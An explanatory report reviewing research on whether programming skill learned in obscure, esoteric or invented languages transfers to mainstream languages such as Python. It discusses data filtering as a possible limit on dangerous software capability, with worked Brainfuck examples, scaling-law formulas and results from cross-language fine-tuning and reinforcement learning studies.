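# How readily coding skill transfers from obscure or invented programming languages to mainstream ones

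## What it means for coding skill to transfer between languages

Large language models learn to program mainly from existing code, and most public code is in a handful of languages. Training in one language nevertheless tends to give a model some ability in others, an effect researchers call transfer. They usually study it to build better tools for languages with little public code. A less common question is how much of a model's skill would carry over to Python or C if all the code in its training data were in a language that almost nobody uses. The answer would help show whether restricting training data in this way could limit dangerous software capability, meaning the ability to find and exploit security flaws or to build programs that harm real systems.

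A mainstream language, such as Python, Java or JavaScript, has a great deal of public code. A low-resource language, such as OCaml, Racket or Cangjie, is a working language with little public code. Low-resource languages can still be important. *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COBOL, which runs critical financial software and may amount to more than 775 billion lines, few of them open to outsiders. An esoteric language is one not meant for practical use. *Esoteric programming language*, a page on the enthusiasts' wiki Esolang, lists the usual motives for designing one as trying out weird ideas, making programming hard, or telling a joke. An invented language is a formal language that researchers make up for an experiment or for training, and it has no outside users.

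### Four kinds of programming knowledge

Whether coding skill transfers between languages depends on which of four kinds of knowledge is involved. The first is syntax, the spelling and punctuation of a language, such as where colons go and which brackets must match. The second is the rules of execution, which determine what the machine does with a correctly spelled line. The third is algorithms and debugging, which cover how to solve a problem step by step and how to find out why a program gives the wrong answer. The fourth is knowledge of libraries (ready-made code that others have published) and of real systems such as networks, databases and operating systems.

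Research on human programmers makes similar distinctions. The review *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) distinguishes syntax from recurring code patterns, the usual structure of programs in a given domain, and abstract concepts such as recursion. *Design Strategies and Knowledge in Object-Oriented Programming* takes up a distinction from the early 1980s between "strategic" plans, which are general solutions that hold in any language, and "implementation" plans, which are specific to one language.

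Knowledge of a particular language overlaps with general skill at program design. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence*, point to Rust's ownership rules, which require a program to make clear which part of it is responsible for each piece of memory. Such rules shape the design of a whole program as well as its syntax.

### One task in two languages

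Adding 3 and 4 takes three lines of Python:

```
a = 3
b = 4
print(a + b)
```

The first line stores 3 under the name `a`, and the second stores 4 under the name `b`. The third adds them, turns the result into text and displays 7.

Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993, has eight commands of one character each. As Esolang's *brainfuck* explains, a program works on a row of memory cells that all start at zero, with a pointer marking the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, while `+` and `-` change the current cell by one. A full stop outputs the character whose code number is in the cell, and a comma reads a character in. Whatever stands between `[` and `]` repeats until the current cell is zero. The same sum then looks like this:

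```
+++
>++++
[<+>-]
++++++++
[<++++++>-]
<.
```

| Line | What happens | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+++` | Add one to the first cell, three times | 3 | 0 |
| `>++++` | Move right; add one, four times | 3 | 4 |
| `[<+>-]` | Until the second cell is empty, add one to the first and take one from the second | 7 | 0 |
| `++++++++` | Set up the second cell as a counter | 7 | 8 |
| `[<++++++>-]` | Eight times over, add six to the first cell | 55 | 0 |
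| `<.` | Move left; output character number 55, the digit "7" | 55 | 0 |

The last three lines are needed because Brainfuck can only output characters, not numbers. In the standard character code, the digit 7 is number 55, so the program has to add 48 to its answer. Python's `print` does this conversion automatically. The Brainfuck version also works only for single-digit sums. With 5 and 5 as inputs, it outputs a colon, which is character 58. Handling two-digit sums correctly takes much more code.

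Brainfuck's syntax is the easiest part to learn because it has only eight symbols. It is harder to follow the rules of execution, especially to track a pointer whose position the code never shows, and to build by hand what Python supplies. Ordinary Brainfuck has no counterpart to library knowledge, so a model could read any amount of it without encountering a function that opens a file.

### How a model learns a language, and how tests score it

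"Trained on Python" can refer to different stages of training. *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe for a coding model as three stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text across a huge collection of prose and code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training rewards those that succeed, which for code usually means passing a set of tests. A model may see no Python in the last two stages and still have read millions of Python files in the first. Developers can prevent that only through data filtering, which removes chosen material before pretraining begins.

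During in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples or documentation in its prompt, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change. Coding agents extend this by editing files, running programs and acting on the results over many steps, so they can also learn about an unfamiliar language from error messages.

The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python. To estimate it, they drew n programs for each problem, counted the c programs that passed the tests, computed 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), and averaged the results over all problems. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If two of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 0.20 and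 pass@5 is about 0.78. The score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written Python problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. A user with tests to pick out the working program gets close to the second figure.

### Transfer, and the baseline it depends on

The source language is the one a model is trained in, and the target language is the one it is tested in. Transfer is the model's score in the target language after training in the source language, minus its score without that training. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 problems in Go, and after reinforcement learning in Python it solves 26. Transfer from Python to Go is +6 points. If the score had dropped to 17, transfer would be −3, which researchers call negative transfer. Negative transfer also affects people. *It's Like Python But* (2018) presents a teaching tool that warns programmers where their knowledge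 of Python will mislead them in a new language.

Most of the difficulty in measuring transfer is in choosing what to compare the trained model with. Suppose a model scores 20 in Go before training on Python and 26 afterwards. If the same amount of training in Go would have raised its score to 40, Python training delivered 6 of a possible 20 points, which a reader could fairly call either a gain or a shortfall. If another copy of the model, trained for as long on mathematics problems, reached 25 in Go, only one of those six points is due to Python in particular.

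Real results depend just as much on the baseline. Baltaji and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to recognise clones, pairs of programs that do the same job in different ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.49 with no fine-tuning, 0.78 after fine-tuning in a language other than the test language, and 0.91 after fine-tuning in the test language. Transfer is +0.29 compared with no fine-tuning and −0.13 compared with fine-tuning in the test language. The +0.29 somewhat overstates how much the source languages help, because a model with no fine-tuning hasn't been trained on the task in any language, and part of the gain comes from learning what to answer.

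Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, instead pretrained models on 64 billion tokens (word fragments) of one language plus 64 billion of a second. They compared these with models trained twice on the same 64 billion tokens of the first language. This comparison shows whether adding a second language works better than repeating the same code, but not whether the second language can substitute for new code in the first.

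Measured transfer also depends on when in training the model is tested. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to do better starting from GPT-3, which had already been trained on a great deal of English, than starting from scratch. After 100 billion tokens of code they saw no improvement, though the models that started from GPT-3 learned faster. Testing early in training would therefore have shown positive transfer from English to Python that was gone by the end. If someone might retrain the model later, learning speed could matter more than the final score.

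### What Turing-completeness does and does not settle

A language is Turing-complete if programs in it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited memory and time. The usual proof is to show that the language can simulate a Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. Nearly every programming language is Turing-complete. The Esolang wiki lists several proofs for Brainfuck, including a universal Turing machine that Daniel Cristofani wrote in it. In principle, a program can therefore translate code from any Turing-complete language into equivalent code in any other.

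*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) depends on the same problems being solvable in different languages. Each of its 80 problems, of which integer addition is one of the easiest, has a solution in Python and in each of five esoteric languages, so a model's failure in Brainfuck does not mean the problem is impossible in that language.

But the guarantee is only that a program exists, not that it is short or that a model can easily learn to write it. Programmers call languages like Brainfuck Turing tarpits because they can express any computation but make most programs hard to write. Sharma and Chopra accept that two difficulties compound in their test, because models have seen little of these languages and the languages are deliberately awkward. The very low scores of leading models therefore don't measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

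Turing-completeness also concerns only computation, so a Turing-complete language may have no way to access a file system. Standard Brainfuck, for example, can only read and write characters. The Esolang wiki links to a simple Unix shell written in Brainfuck that controls a real file system, but it relies on a separate virtual machine that executes the program's output as commands.

### Two expectations

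Programming skill may be mostly independent of language. Wu and colleagues argue that most programming skills are universal, so ability gained in one language should transfer to the others, much as a person can learn an algorithm in one language and write it in another. Yang and colleagues add that all programming languages share core concepts for handling data and controlling logic, however different they look. If this is right, a model trained to be good at either Python or an obscure language should need little more than a manual to work in the other.

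The rival expectation is that a model's skill in a language depends on the amount of data in that language. In May 2026 Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public projects tagged Python on the code-sharing site GitHub, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. Jiang and colleagues note that tutorials and question-and-answer pages are just as unevenly distributed. Wu and colleagues add that a model might fail to connect the programming languages it has read because the training data holds few clues that two pieces of code mean the same thing. People discuss the same subjects in every natural language, but they rarely write the same program in both Python and Ruby, because programmers use the two for different jobs.

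Knowledge of algorithms could carry over between languages while syntax and libraries need fresh data. The way a program fails can hint at which knowledge is missing. Sharma and Chopra separate programs that the language's interpreter rejects from programs that run but print the wrong answer. A rejected program suggests missing knowledge of syntax, while a wrong answer suggests a weak grasp of the execution rules or the algorithm. Among human learners, *Tapping into the Natural Language System with Artificial Languages when Learning Programming* (2024) found transfer to Python from another programming language and from a natural language, but none from Brocanto, an artificial language. Results from people may not apply to models, but this one counts against the idea that practice with any rule-bound system is enough for transfer.

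### The problem of direction

Most experiments train models on mainstream languages and test them on obscure ones, because the demand is for better tools for obscure languages. A model whose only training code is in obscure or invented languages would have to transfer its skill in the opposite direction, and there are good reasons not to assume that the results hold in reverse.

Transfer is often lopsided even between mainstream languages. Yang and colleagues found that adding Python to the training data helped all six other languages, while adding five of those six made the model slightly worse at Python. Transfer between natural languages can also be lopsided. *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that for 12 of 14 non-English source languages, a model did at least as well when tested in English as in the source language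 itself. Because the model had read plenty of English in pretraining, this result is weaker evidence for transfer from small languages to large ones than it first appears.

Wu and colleagues state that transfer of this kind works well in natural languages provided that pretraining included raw text in the target language. A model that had never read Python code would not meet this condition, and would know Python only from prose about programming.

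The content of the code differs too. Public Python includes web servers, scientific software and network management tools, while public Brainfuck is mostly puzzles. A developer could reduce this difference by running mainstream code through a translator, which would keep the algorithms but change how they are written. Two models "trained only on an unfamiliar language" can therefore have learned from very different programs. Some asymmetries also don't favour the mainstream source. Jiang and colleagues report that models find it harder to translate code into languages with strict rules about data types than into a permissive one like Python.

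Baltaji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20 source languages, including Brainfuck, and tested them on languages with little data for the task, such as Dart and COBOL. Brainfuck was the worst source language for clone detection, with a mean score of 0.55 against 0.81 for JavaScript, but came fourth for repairing damaged code, with 0.77. The repair score is doubtful because the researchers damaged working programs by inserting, deleting or swapping small pieces of code, then scored each repair by its overlap with the original text. A model can therefore score well by copying most of its input. Chen and colleagues had found that overlap scores of this type do not reliably separate working programs from broken ones. The model had also been pretrained on eight mainstream languages before it was fine-tuned on Brainfuck, so only the fine-tuning went from an obscure language to better-known ones.

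## How much training in one language is worth in another

Researchers can measure transfer in data as well as in test points, by working out how much extra code in the target language would have brought the same improvement. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did this for Python in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained some models on Python from scratch and fine-tuned others on Python after pretraining them, either on English text alone or on an equal mix of English text and code in other languages, mainly C, Java, JavaScript and C++. The evidence therefore covers transfer from English and mainstream programming languages to another mainstream language.

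### Pretraining converted into Python

Hernandez and colleagues scored each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in code it hasn't seen. They defined the effective data transferred as the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained model of the same size. If the pretrained model is fine-tuned on 1 million characters of Python and the model trained from scratch needs 500 million to reach the same loss, the effective data transferred is 499 million characters. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on text was worth about a thousand times as much Python as the fine-tuning set.

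As long as Python was scarce, a short formula fitted the results well:

effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (parameters)^β

Both amounts of data are measured in characters of Python. The parameter count excludes the weights that encode vocabulary and word position. The exponent α sets how fast the transferred amount grows as the fine-tuning set grows, and β does the same for model size. The constant k sets the overall level. Hernandez and colleagues read a small α as a sign that the pretraining data is close to the target. They stress that this closeness depends on the direction of transfer, so the α from text to Python need not equal the α from Python to text.

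| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 million characters of Python. For the two kinds of pretraining, the formula gives:

- Text: 19,000 × 1,000,000^0.18 × 1,000,000,000^0.38 = 19,000 × 12.0 × 2,630 ≈ 600 million characters
- Text and code: 210,000 × 1,000,000^0.096 × 1,000,000,000^0.38 = 210,000 × 3.77 × 2,630 ≈ 2.1 billion characters

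Replacing half the text with code in other languages made pretraining about 3.5 times as valuable. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the model, because β is the same in both rows. It shrinks as the amount of Python grows, from about 11 with one character to 2.4 with 100 million.

Making up this factor of 3.5 through fine-tuning takes a lot of data, because with α at only 0.18, extra Python raises the transferred amount slowly. By the same formula, the text-only model would need about 350 million characters of Python to match the model trained on other code and then on 1 million characters of Python.

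Hernandez and colleagues were nonetheless surprised at how little the other languages helped. They extrapolated to a model the size of GPT-3 that had seen almost no Python, and estimated that pretraining on text alone was equivalent to 370 million characters of Python, and pretraining on text and code to 4.1 billion. They had expected a gap of more than ten times. The code came from a collection of 240 billion characters, so even a gain of several billion is small by comparison. They concluded that training on Python is much better than training on other programming languages.

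### What the formula leaves out

The fit holds only when the fine-tuning data is at most a tenth of what the model would need to get within 1% of its best possible performance. With more data than that, pretraining can hurt performance. Small pretrained models never caught up with small models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest that pretraining leaves the weights in a state that is hard to recover from.

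Loss is also an indirect guide to programming ability, because it measures how well a model predicts text, not whether its programs work. The experiments used settings tuned for English, and on the smallest datasets training ended before the learning rate had finished its planned rise. Stray Python in the "English" text might also have explained the result, since the apparent transfer was about what a model would get from a text collection that was 0.3% Python. To test this, the researchers added 0.3% Python to the English text. If stray code had been the whole explanation, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times, so most of the effect was real transfer from English.

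For unfamiliar languages, the largest limitation is that Python was the only target and the other languages were always mixed together. We therefore can't use these constants to work out the value of training on C alone, let alone on an obscure language such as Brainfuck. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later extended the approach to several pairs of datasets, and predicted loss directly from the number of pretraining steps and the amount of fine-tuning data. It covered language datasets in general and did not compare programming languages with each other.

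### Nearly two thousand language pairs

Baltaji and colleagues compared individual languages, between 10 and 41 depending on the task. They started from CodeT5, a 220-million-parameter model pretrained on code in Ruby, JavaScript, Go, Python, Java, PHP, C and C#. For each of four tasks, they fine-tuned a separate copy in each source language, 58 copies in all. They then tested every copy in every target language, without training examples for the task in that language, which produced 1,808 results.

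Two of the tasks are the clone detection and code repair described earlier. In error detection the model judges whether a program will compile, or load in an interpreter. In algorithm tagging, which the paper calls solution domain classification, the model names the techniques behind a solution, such as sorting or graphs. Repair is scored by overlap with the original text, which is a doubtful measure. The other three tasks are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

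| Task | Source × target languages | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned in another language | Fine-tuned in the same language | Share of the same-language gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm tagging | 11 × 11 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 92% |
| Clone detection | 21 × 41 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 69% |
| Code repair | 20 × 38 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 67% |
| Error detection | 6 × 11 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 55% |

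The last column divides the gain from training in another language by the gain from training in the same language. The ratios are rough because the same-language averages cover fewer languages than the cross-language ones. Still, the order of the tasks fits the idea that knowledge of algorithms carries over but knowledge of syntax doesn't. Sorting algorithms work the same way in any language, so a model can learn to recognise them in Java and then recognise them in Go. Whether a program compiles depends on the rules of its language, and on that task training in another language gave little more than half the gain of training in the same one.

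### Good sources, good targets and what predicts them

Six languages served as sources in all four tasks. Kotlin, a relative of Java, had the best average rank, followed by JavaScript and Java, with C++ last. Kotlin's rank is surprising because CodeT5's pretraining data included none of it. For low-resource targets alone, JavaScript and Java tied for first. With 20 sources, tested only on clone detection and repair, JavaScript came first and Scala and Haskell tied for second. Among the ten targets common to all the tasks, Java and Go gained most from other languages, and Python came last, behind C++. Dart and TypeScript did best among the low-resource targets, and the calculator language bc and the Vim editor's scripting language did worst.

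These rankings make the differences look bigger than they are. In error detection, the six common sources scored between 0.62 and 0.67, and five of them were within 0.01 of each other. Baltaji and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

A model fine-tuned on Ruby scored 0.93 at detecting code clones in Crystal, whose syntax Ruby inspired, and one fine-tuned on Lisp scored 0.86 on Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. But kinship doesn't explain every result, since the best source language for COBOL was Haskell, with a score of 0.85, and the two have almost nothing in common.

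To find out what makes a good source, Baltaji and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model to rank the source languages for each target. Its inputs described each pair of languages:

- whether the two handle data types and memory in the same way
- how many keywords, names, operators and other tokens they share
- how hard and how long the problems in each dataset were
- whether CodeT5 had read either language in pretraining

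On target languages left out of its training, this ranking model beat a simple rule that picks the source language closest to the target in the family tree of programming languages, although the error bars overlapped. Shared keywords and shared names mattered most on average. For algorithm tagging, the difficulty of the problems was among the most important inputs. Whether CodeT5 had been pretrained on either language mattered comparatively little.

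A language with odd punctuation but ordinary English names might transfer much better than its appearance suggests. Programmers usually use similar names, such as `count` or `max_value`, from one language to the next, and the names hint at what the code is for, whereas Brainfuck has no names. The importance of names is inferred from correlations, however. This study did not remove the names from a source language to see whether transfer fell.

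### The check on a larger model

CodeT5 is tiny by current standards, so Baltaji and colleagues ran a fifth task, code generation, on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They put three solved functions in a source language into the prompt, asked for a function in a target language, and ran the result against tests. They did this for ten source and ten target languages, without fine-tuning the model.

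Their ranking method again identified the best source languages better than the alternatives did. The most useful inputs were now whether both languages write out data types explicitly, and how many literal values, such as numbers and pieces of quoted text, their programs share. This supports the claim that some sources are predictably better than others, but it doesn't show that examples in another language help at all. Wu and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning in one language did little for others, interpret the same experiment as showing that foreign examples often made the model perform worse than no examples. Llama 3.3 was also already proficient in all the mainstream target languages, and three functions in a prompt amount to very little training.

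### Rare sources and mainstream targets

Most of the best-known results from the Baltaji study concern transfer to low-resource languages. The study also tested the opposite direction in its clone detection and repair tasks, which had rare languages among their sources and Python, Java and C among their targets. The paper presents those individual scores in heat maps and bases its rankings on averages, which are still enough to set a lower limit.

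After fine-tuning on clone detection in another language, the model scored 0.83 on Python, averaged over some twenty source languages, against 0.50 with no fine-tuning. At least eight of those languages are not mainstream: Haskell, D, Nim, Brainfuck, Fortran, Awk, Lisp and Pascal. If those eight had averaged only 0.50, the other dozen or so would have needed to average more than 1, the maximum score. So fine-tuning in the rarer languages must, on average, have helped with Python. The same reasoning applies to Java, where the average was 0.86, against 0.44 with no fine-tuning.

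Kotlin, which was absent from CodeT5's pretraining data, gives a more direct figure. In algorithm tagging, where every target language had plenty of training data for the task, Kotlin was the best of the six common source languages, with an average of 0.50 against 0.49 for Java and Python. A model can therefore learn a task from a language absent from its pretraining and then perform it in mainstream languages. But Kotlin wasn't wholly unfamiliar to CodeT5, because it closely resembles Java, and the pretraining data included a lot of Java.

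Brainfuck is the only esoteric source language in the study. Its average in clone detection, reported earlier, is barely above the roughly 0.5 scored on the same low-resource targets without fine-tuning. In code repair it was the best source for both Clojure and Bash, but this result is so odd that it probably reflects the weakness of the repair score.

In all these cases, as with Brainfuck, only the fine-tuning was in a rare language. Fine-tuning in Haskell could teach a model what a code clone is, and the model could then apply the idea to Python, which it could already read. A model that had never been trained on Python would have to apply the idea without that ability.

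### Two languages in pretraining

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their models from scratch. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on seven languages: Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. The first 420 used one language at a time, with ten sizes of model and six amounts of data, from 2 billion to 64 billion tokens. To each language they fitted a standard scaling law:

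loss = (N_c / N)^α_N + (D_c / D)^α_D + L∞

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constants N_c and D_c set the scale, and the exponents α_N and α_D set how quickly loss falls as the model or the dataset grows. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. It was lowest for C#, at 0.288, and highest for Python, at 0.566. The researchers attribute this to C#'s strict rules and Python's freedom of style. Strict languages are more predictable, but that doesn't mean a model writes better programs in them. They also say that Python has the largest exponents and so gains most from scale, but the fitted values don't support this. Python's exponent for model size, 0.221, is the smallest of the seven.

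These 420 models don't provide evidence of transfer, because the fits describe each model's loss in the language it was trained on. The earlier comparison tested transfer by either adding a second language or repeating the first. The table shows the gain from adding the second language over repetition, as a percentage of the loss. Negative values mean the second language did worse than repetition.

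| Target | + Python | + Java | + JavaScript | + TypeScript | + C# | + Go | + Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | – | 1.4 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| Java | 6.0 | – | 12.6 | 12.1 | 20.6 | 10.7 | 12.4 |
| JavaScript | 5.5 | 3.0 | – | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| TypeScript | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | – | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| C# | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.7 | – | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Go | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 | – | 2.9 |
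| Rust | 3.9 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | – |

Java is the exception, as the gains in the other rows stay below 6%. Its loss fell from 0.903 with repeated Java to 0.718 with C#, a close relative, but it also gained more than 10% from Go and Rust, which are not closely related to it. The most likely explanation is that the run with repeated Java went unusually badly, which made almost any other language look helpful by comparison.

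Even the small gains in the table were measured only in models that had read 64 billion tokens of their target language. The experiment shows that Rust is a slightly worse supplement to Python than more of the same Python, but not how well a model that had read only Rust would do in Python.

The formula that Yang and colleagues built from these results has the same limit. It replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number:

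effective tokens = total tokens × (1 + γ × sum of p_i × p_j × τ_ij over all pairs of different languages)

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of two languages in the data, τ_ij is the measured benefit between them, and γ is a fitted constant. If one language makes up all of the data, every product p_i × p_j is zero and the transfer term disappears. The other constants in the law are share-weighted averages over the languages in the mix, so a language with a share of zero has no influence on the prediction. A developer can use the law to divide a budget among known languages, but not to predict performance in a language that the model was not trained on.

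Two further experiments show how much the target's own data matters. In the first, Yang and colleagues compared an equal split among the seven languages with one that gave about 27 billion more tokens to Python and fewer to some others. The model's pass@1 in Python rose from 23.2% to 29.9%, while its scores in the other languages tested changed by less than two points. In the second, they joined Python programs to their translations in the same training document. A model with 7 billion parameters became better at translating between pairs it had never seen joined, such as Java and Go, and its loss fell from 0.102 to 0.076. Its scores for writing programs changed unevenly, rising from 14.6% to 32.3% in Java and falling from 34.2% to 26.2% in Python, with a small average gain. All seven languages were again in the training data, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test low-resource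 languages.

### One language alone

*Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing a model that had read only one programming language. The Amazon team pretrained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters, each on 210 billion tokens of a single language, either Python, Java or JavaScript. They also trained models on all three languages together, with 210 billion tokens of each. They then converted a set of basic Python problems into more than ten other languages. Each prompt gave the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the researchers ran the model's completed function against tests.

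Transfer was much stronger in some directions than in others. Models trained only on Python did well in Java, but models trained only on Java or only on JavaScript scored close to zero in Python. All three kinds of model scored reasonably well in JavaScript.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues attribute this mainly to what they call spillover. They sorted their training files by extension, but a Python file can contain other languages. Python web projects often embed JavaScript, and projects such as Jython mix Python with Java. The "Python-only" models would therefore have been trained on a fair amount of JavaScript and Java, while the Java and JavaScript files contained hardly any Python. This fits the finding that the three-language models scored almost the same in Python as the Python-only ones. But the researchers did not count the spillover, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

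If it is right, much apparent transfer between languages is ordinary learning from a small amount of target-language code. The Java-to-Python result would then be the best available estimate of transfer without that code, and that estimate is near zero on the first attempt. This is a striking failure because Java and Python share loops, functions, lists and objects, and 210 billion tokens is a lot of training.

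A model that scores near zero in a language may still have learned something useful. Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that in unfamiliar languages, many failures were syntax errors or came from the model switching to a similar language it knew better. Including three solved examples in the prompt reduced these errors considerably. When the prompt also included a solution in another language, models could solve problems they otherwise failed. In these cases, the models had more trouble with the target language's syntax than with following an algorithm.

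Their three-language models had higher loss in each language than their single-language models, yet at larger sizes they wrote more programs that passed the tests. A 2% difference in loss, like those in Yang and colleagues' table, may therefore correspond to no difference in working programs, or even to one in the opposite direction.

### A model that has read one unusual language

The averages in this section overstate how well a model would do on its first attempts at Python if it had been trained only on English and a large amount of code in one unusual language. CodeT5 and Llama 3.3 were pretrained on data that included Python, and Yang and colleagues put the target language into every mixture. Most of the source languages were also related to the targets and shared many of their keywords and names. The closest precedent is the Java-only model, and an unusual language would normally be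 further from Python than Java is. It is reasonable to expect a score near zero on the first attempt unless the prompt includes examples or a manual.

*Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) suggests that a variety of problems in the training data helps more than a variety of syntax. Its experiment used a different task, in which models predict a numerical property of a program from its code. The total number of training examples stayed fixed while the main part of the data covered one, two, four or six languages, and adding languages brought no clear improvement on languages the model hadn't trained on. However, the models started from an encoder that already handled many languages. If the suggestion also holds for writing programs, having only one language to learn from may not be the main handicap, and a huge and varied collection of code translated into one strange language would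 prepare a model for Python much better than a collection of Brainfuck puzzles.

Hernandez and colleagues' formula gives a rough range for how well the model would do after reading some Python. In the worst case, the unusual code doesn't help at all, and the model behaves as if it had read only English. With 1 billion parameters, it would then need the 350 million characters of Python worked out above to match a model that had read ordinary code in other languages and 1 million characters of Python. That is 350 times as much Python, but still less than 2% of the 22 billion characters that the researchers had collected from GitHub by 2021. If the unusual code helps as much as the ordinary mixture, 1 million characters would be enough.

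Long training in a strange language might make a model's weights hard to change. This effect, called ossification, could in principle slow this recovery. Hernandez and colleagues saw it only in small models trained on abundant Python, and they thought large models might behave differently. Someone with that much Python could instead train a small model from scratch.

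## Reinforcement learning in one language, tested in others

Wu and colleagues found that the coding skill Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, gained from reinforcement learning in one language mostly didn't carry over to others. It ought to have carried over if the training had made the model better at solving problems and not just at imitating existing code in one language. Reinforcement learning could in principle do this, because it rewards a model for writing its own programs that work.

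### Rewards in a single language

The researchers started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They trained it on 6,617 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Each problem is a description in English with a set of tests that feed text to a program and check what it prints. To train the model in Python, they told it to answer in Python, ran each answer and gave a reward only if the program passed every test. To train it in Lua, they kept the same problems and tests but told it to answer in Lua and ran the answers as Lua.

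Training then makes the rewarded kind of answer more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight fail, their scores are identical, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

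Wu and colleagues tested the trained models on 377 other Codeforces problems in Go, PHP and Ruby. For each of these target languages, they trained separate models in ten other languages, from Python and C++ to Bash and Lua. Most of the evidence therefore concerns transfer from mainstream languages to somewhat less common ones. None of the languages is obscure, and Llama 3.1 could already write some code in all three target languages.

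Reinforcement learning in the target language raised the score steadily over 1,000 training steps. Training in a different language brought little improvement, and in some cases the score fell. Wu and colleagues report averages over the ten source languages, not scores for each pair, so their results don't show whether PHP helps Ruby more than C does. Even after training in the target language, first-attempt scores were below 10%, and one percentage point is fewer than four of the 377 problems.

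Meta's instruction tuning might have caused the failure, because it included training on preferences between answers. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the base model, which has had only pretraining, and fine-tuned it themselves in each source language before the reinforcement learning. They found much the same pattern.

Training a model in one language can also make it worse at others without any reinforcement learning. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) fine-tuned the same base model on Python with a standard method that adds a small number of trainable weights. The share of Python problems it solved within three attempts rose from 36% to 42%, but the share of Go problems fell from 48% to 34%. When they instead updated only the parts of the network most important for Python, the Python share rose from 36% to 46% and the Go share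 fell from 48% to 38%.

One possible reason for the failure is that a weak model learns some language-specific habits from rewards, such as reading input correctly or avoiding a common crash. These would raise its Python score without making it any better at algorithms. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues didn't break down the errors. Their own explanation is that the model had never learned to connect equivalent programs in different languages.

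### Fine-tuning on parallel programs first

To make that connection, Wu and colleagues added a fine-tuning stage with parallel programs, which do the same job in different languages. They call the method Parallel-SFT, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. It has four steps:

1. Collect problems with known Python solutions. The researchers used 3,111 problems from two public datasets and left out anything from Codeforces, which they needed for the later stages.
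2. Translate the solutions. They had Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, rewrite each Python program in ten other languages. About 57% of its translations passed the tests, and they discarded the rest. This left about 6.2 million programs.
3. Fine-tune the base model on 142,000 of these programs, mixed with ordinary instruction data. The model might see a request for binary search in Python with its answer, and elsewhere the same request for Java with an equivalent answer.
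4. Apply reinforcement learning in one source language, either C++ or Python, and test in Go, PHP and Ruby, which the fine-tuning data left out.

A gain over the original model could come from the extra languages, the extra problems or the parallel programs. To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues compared several fine-tuning datasets with the same 3,111 problems and the same number of programs.

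| Fine-tuning data | Languages in which each problem appears | Programs per problem in each of those languages |
|---|---|---|
| Source language only | 1 | about 46 |
| Eight languages, not parallel | 1, varying from problem to problem | about 46 |
| Eight languages, parallel | 8 | about 6 |
| Target language only | 1 | about 46 |

The model with target-language data also had its reinforcement learning in the target language, so its results show what training can achieve when no transfer is needed.

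When C++ was the source language, fine-tuning on eight languages without parallel programs led to better transfer than fine-tuning on C++ alone. Using parallel programs improved transfer further and gave the best results in Go, PHP and Ruby throughout the reinforcement learning. Because the two eight-language sets contain the same languages and the same number of programs, the further improvement must come from how the problems are spread across languages. The improvement is still modest in absolute terms, since first-attempt scores in the three unseen languages stayed below 10%.

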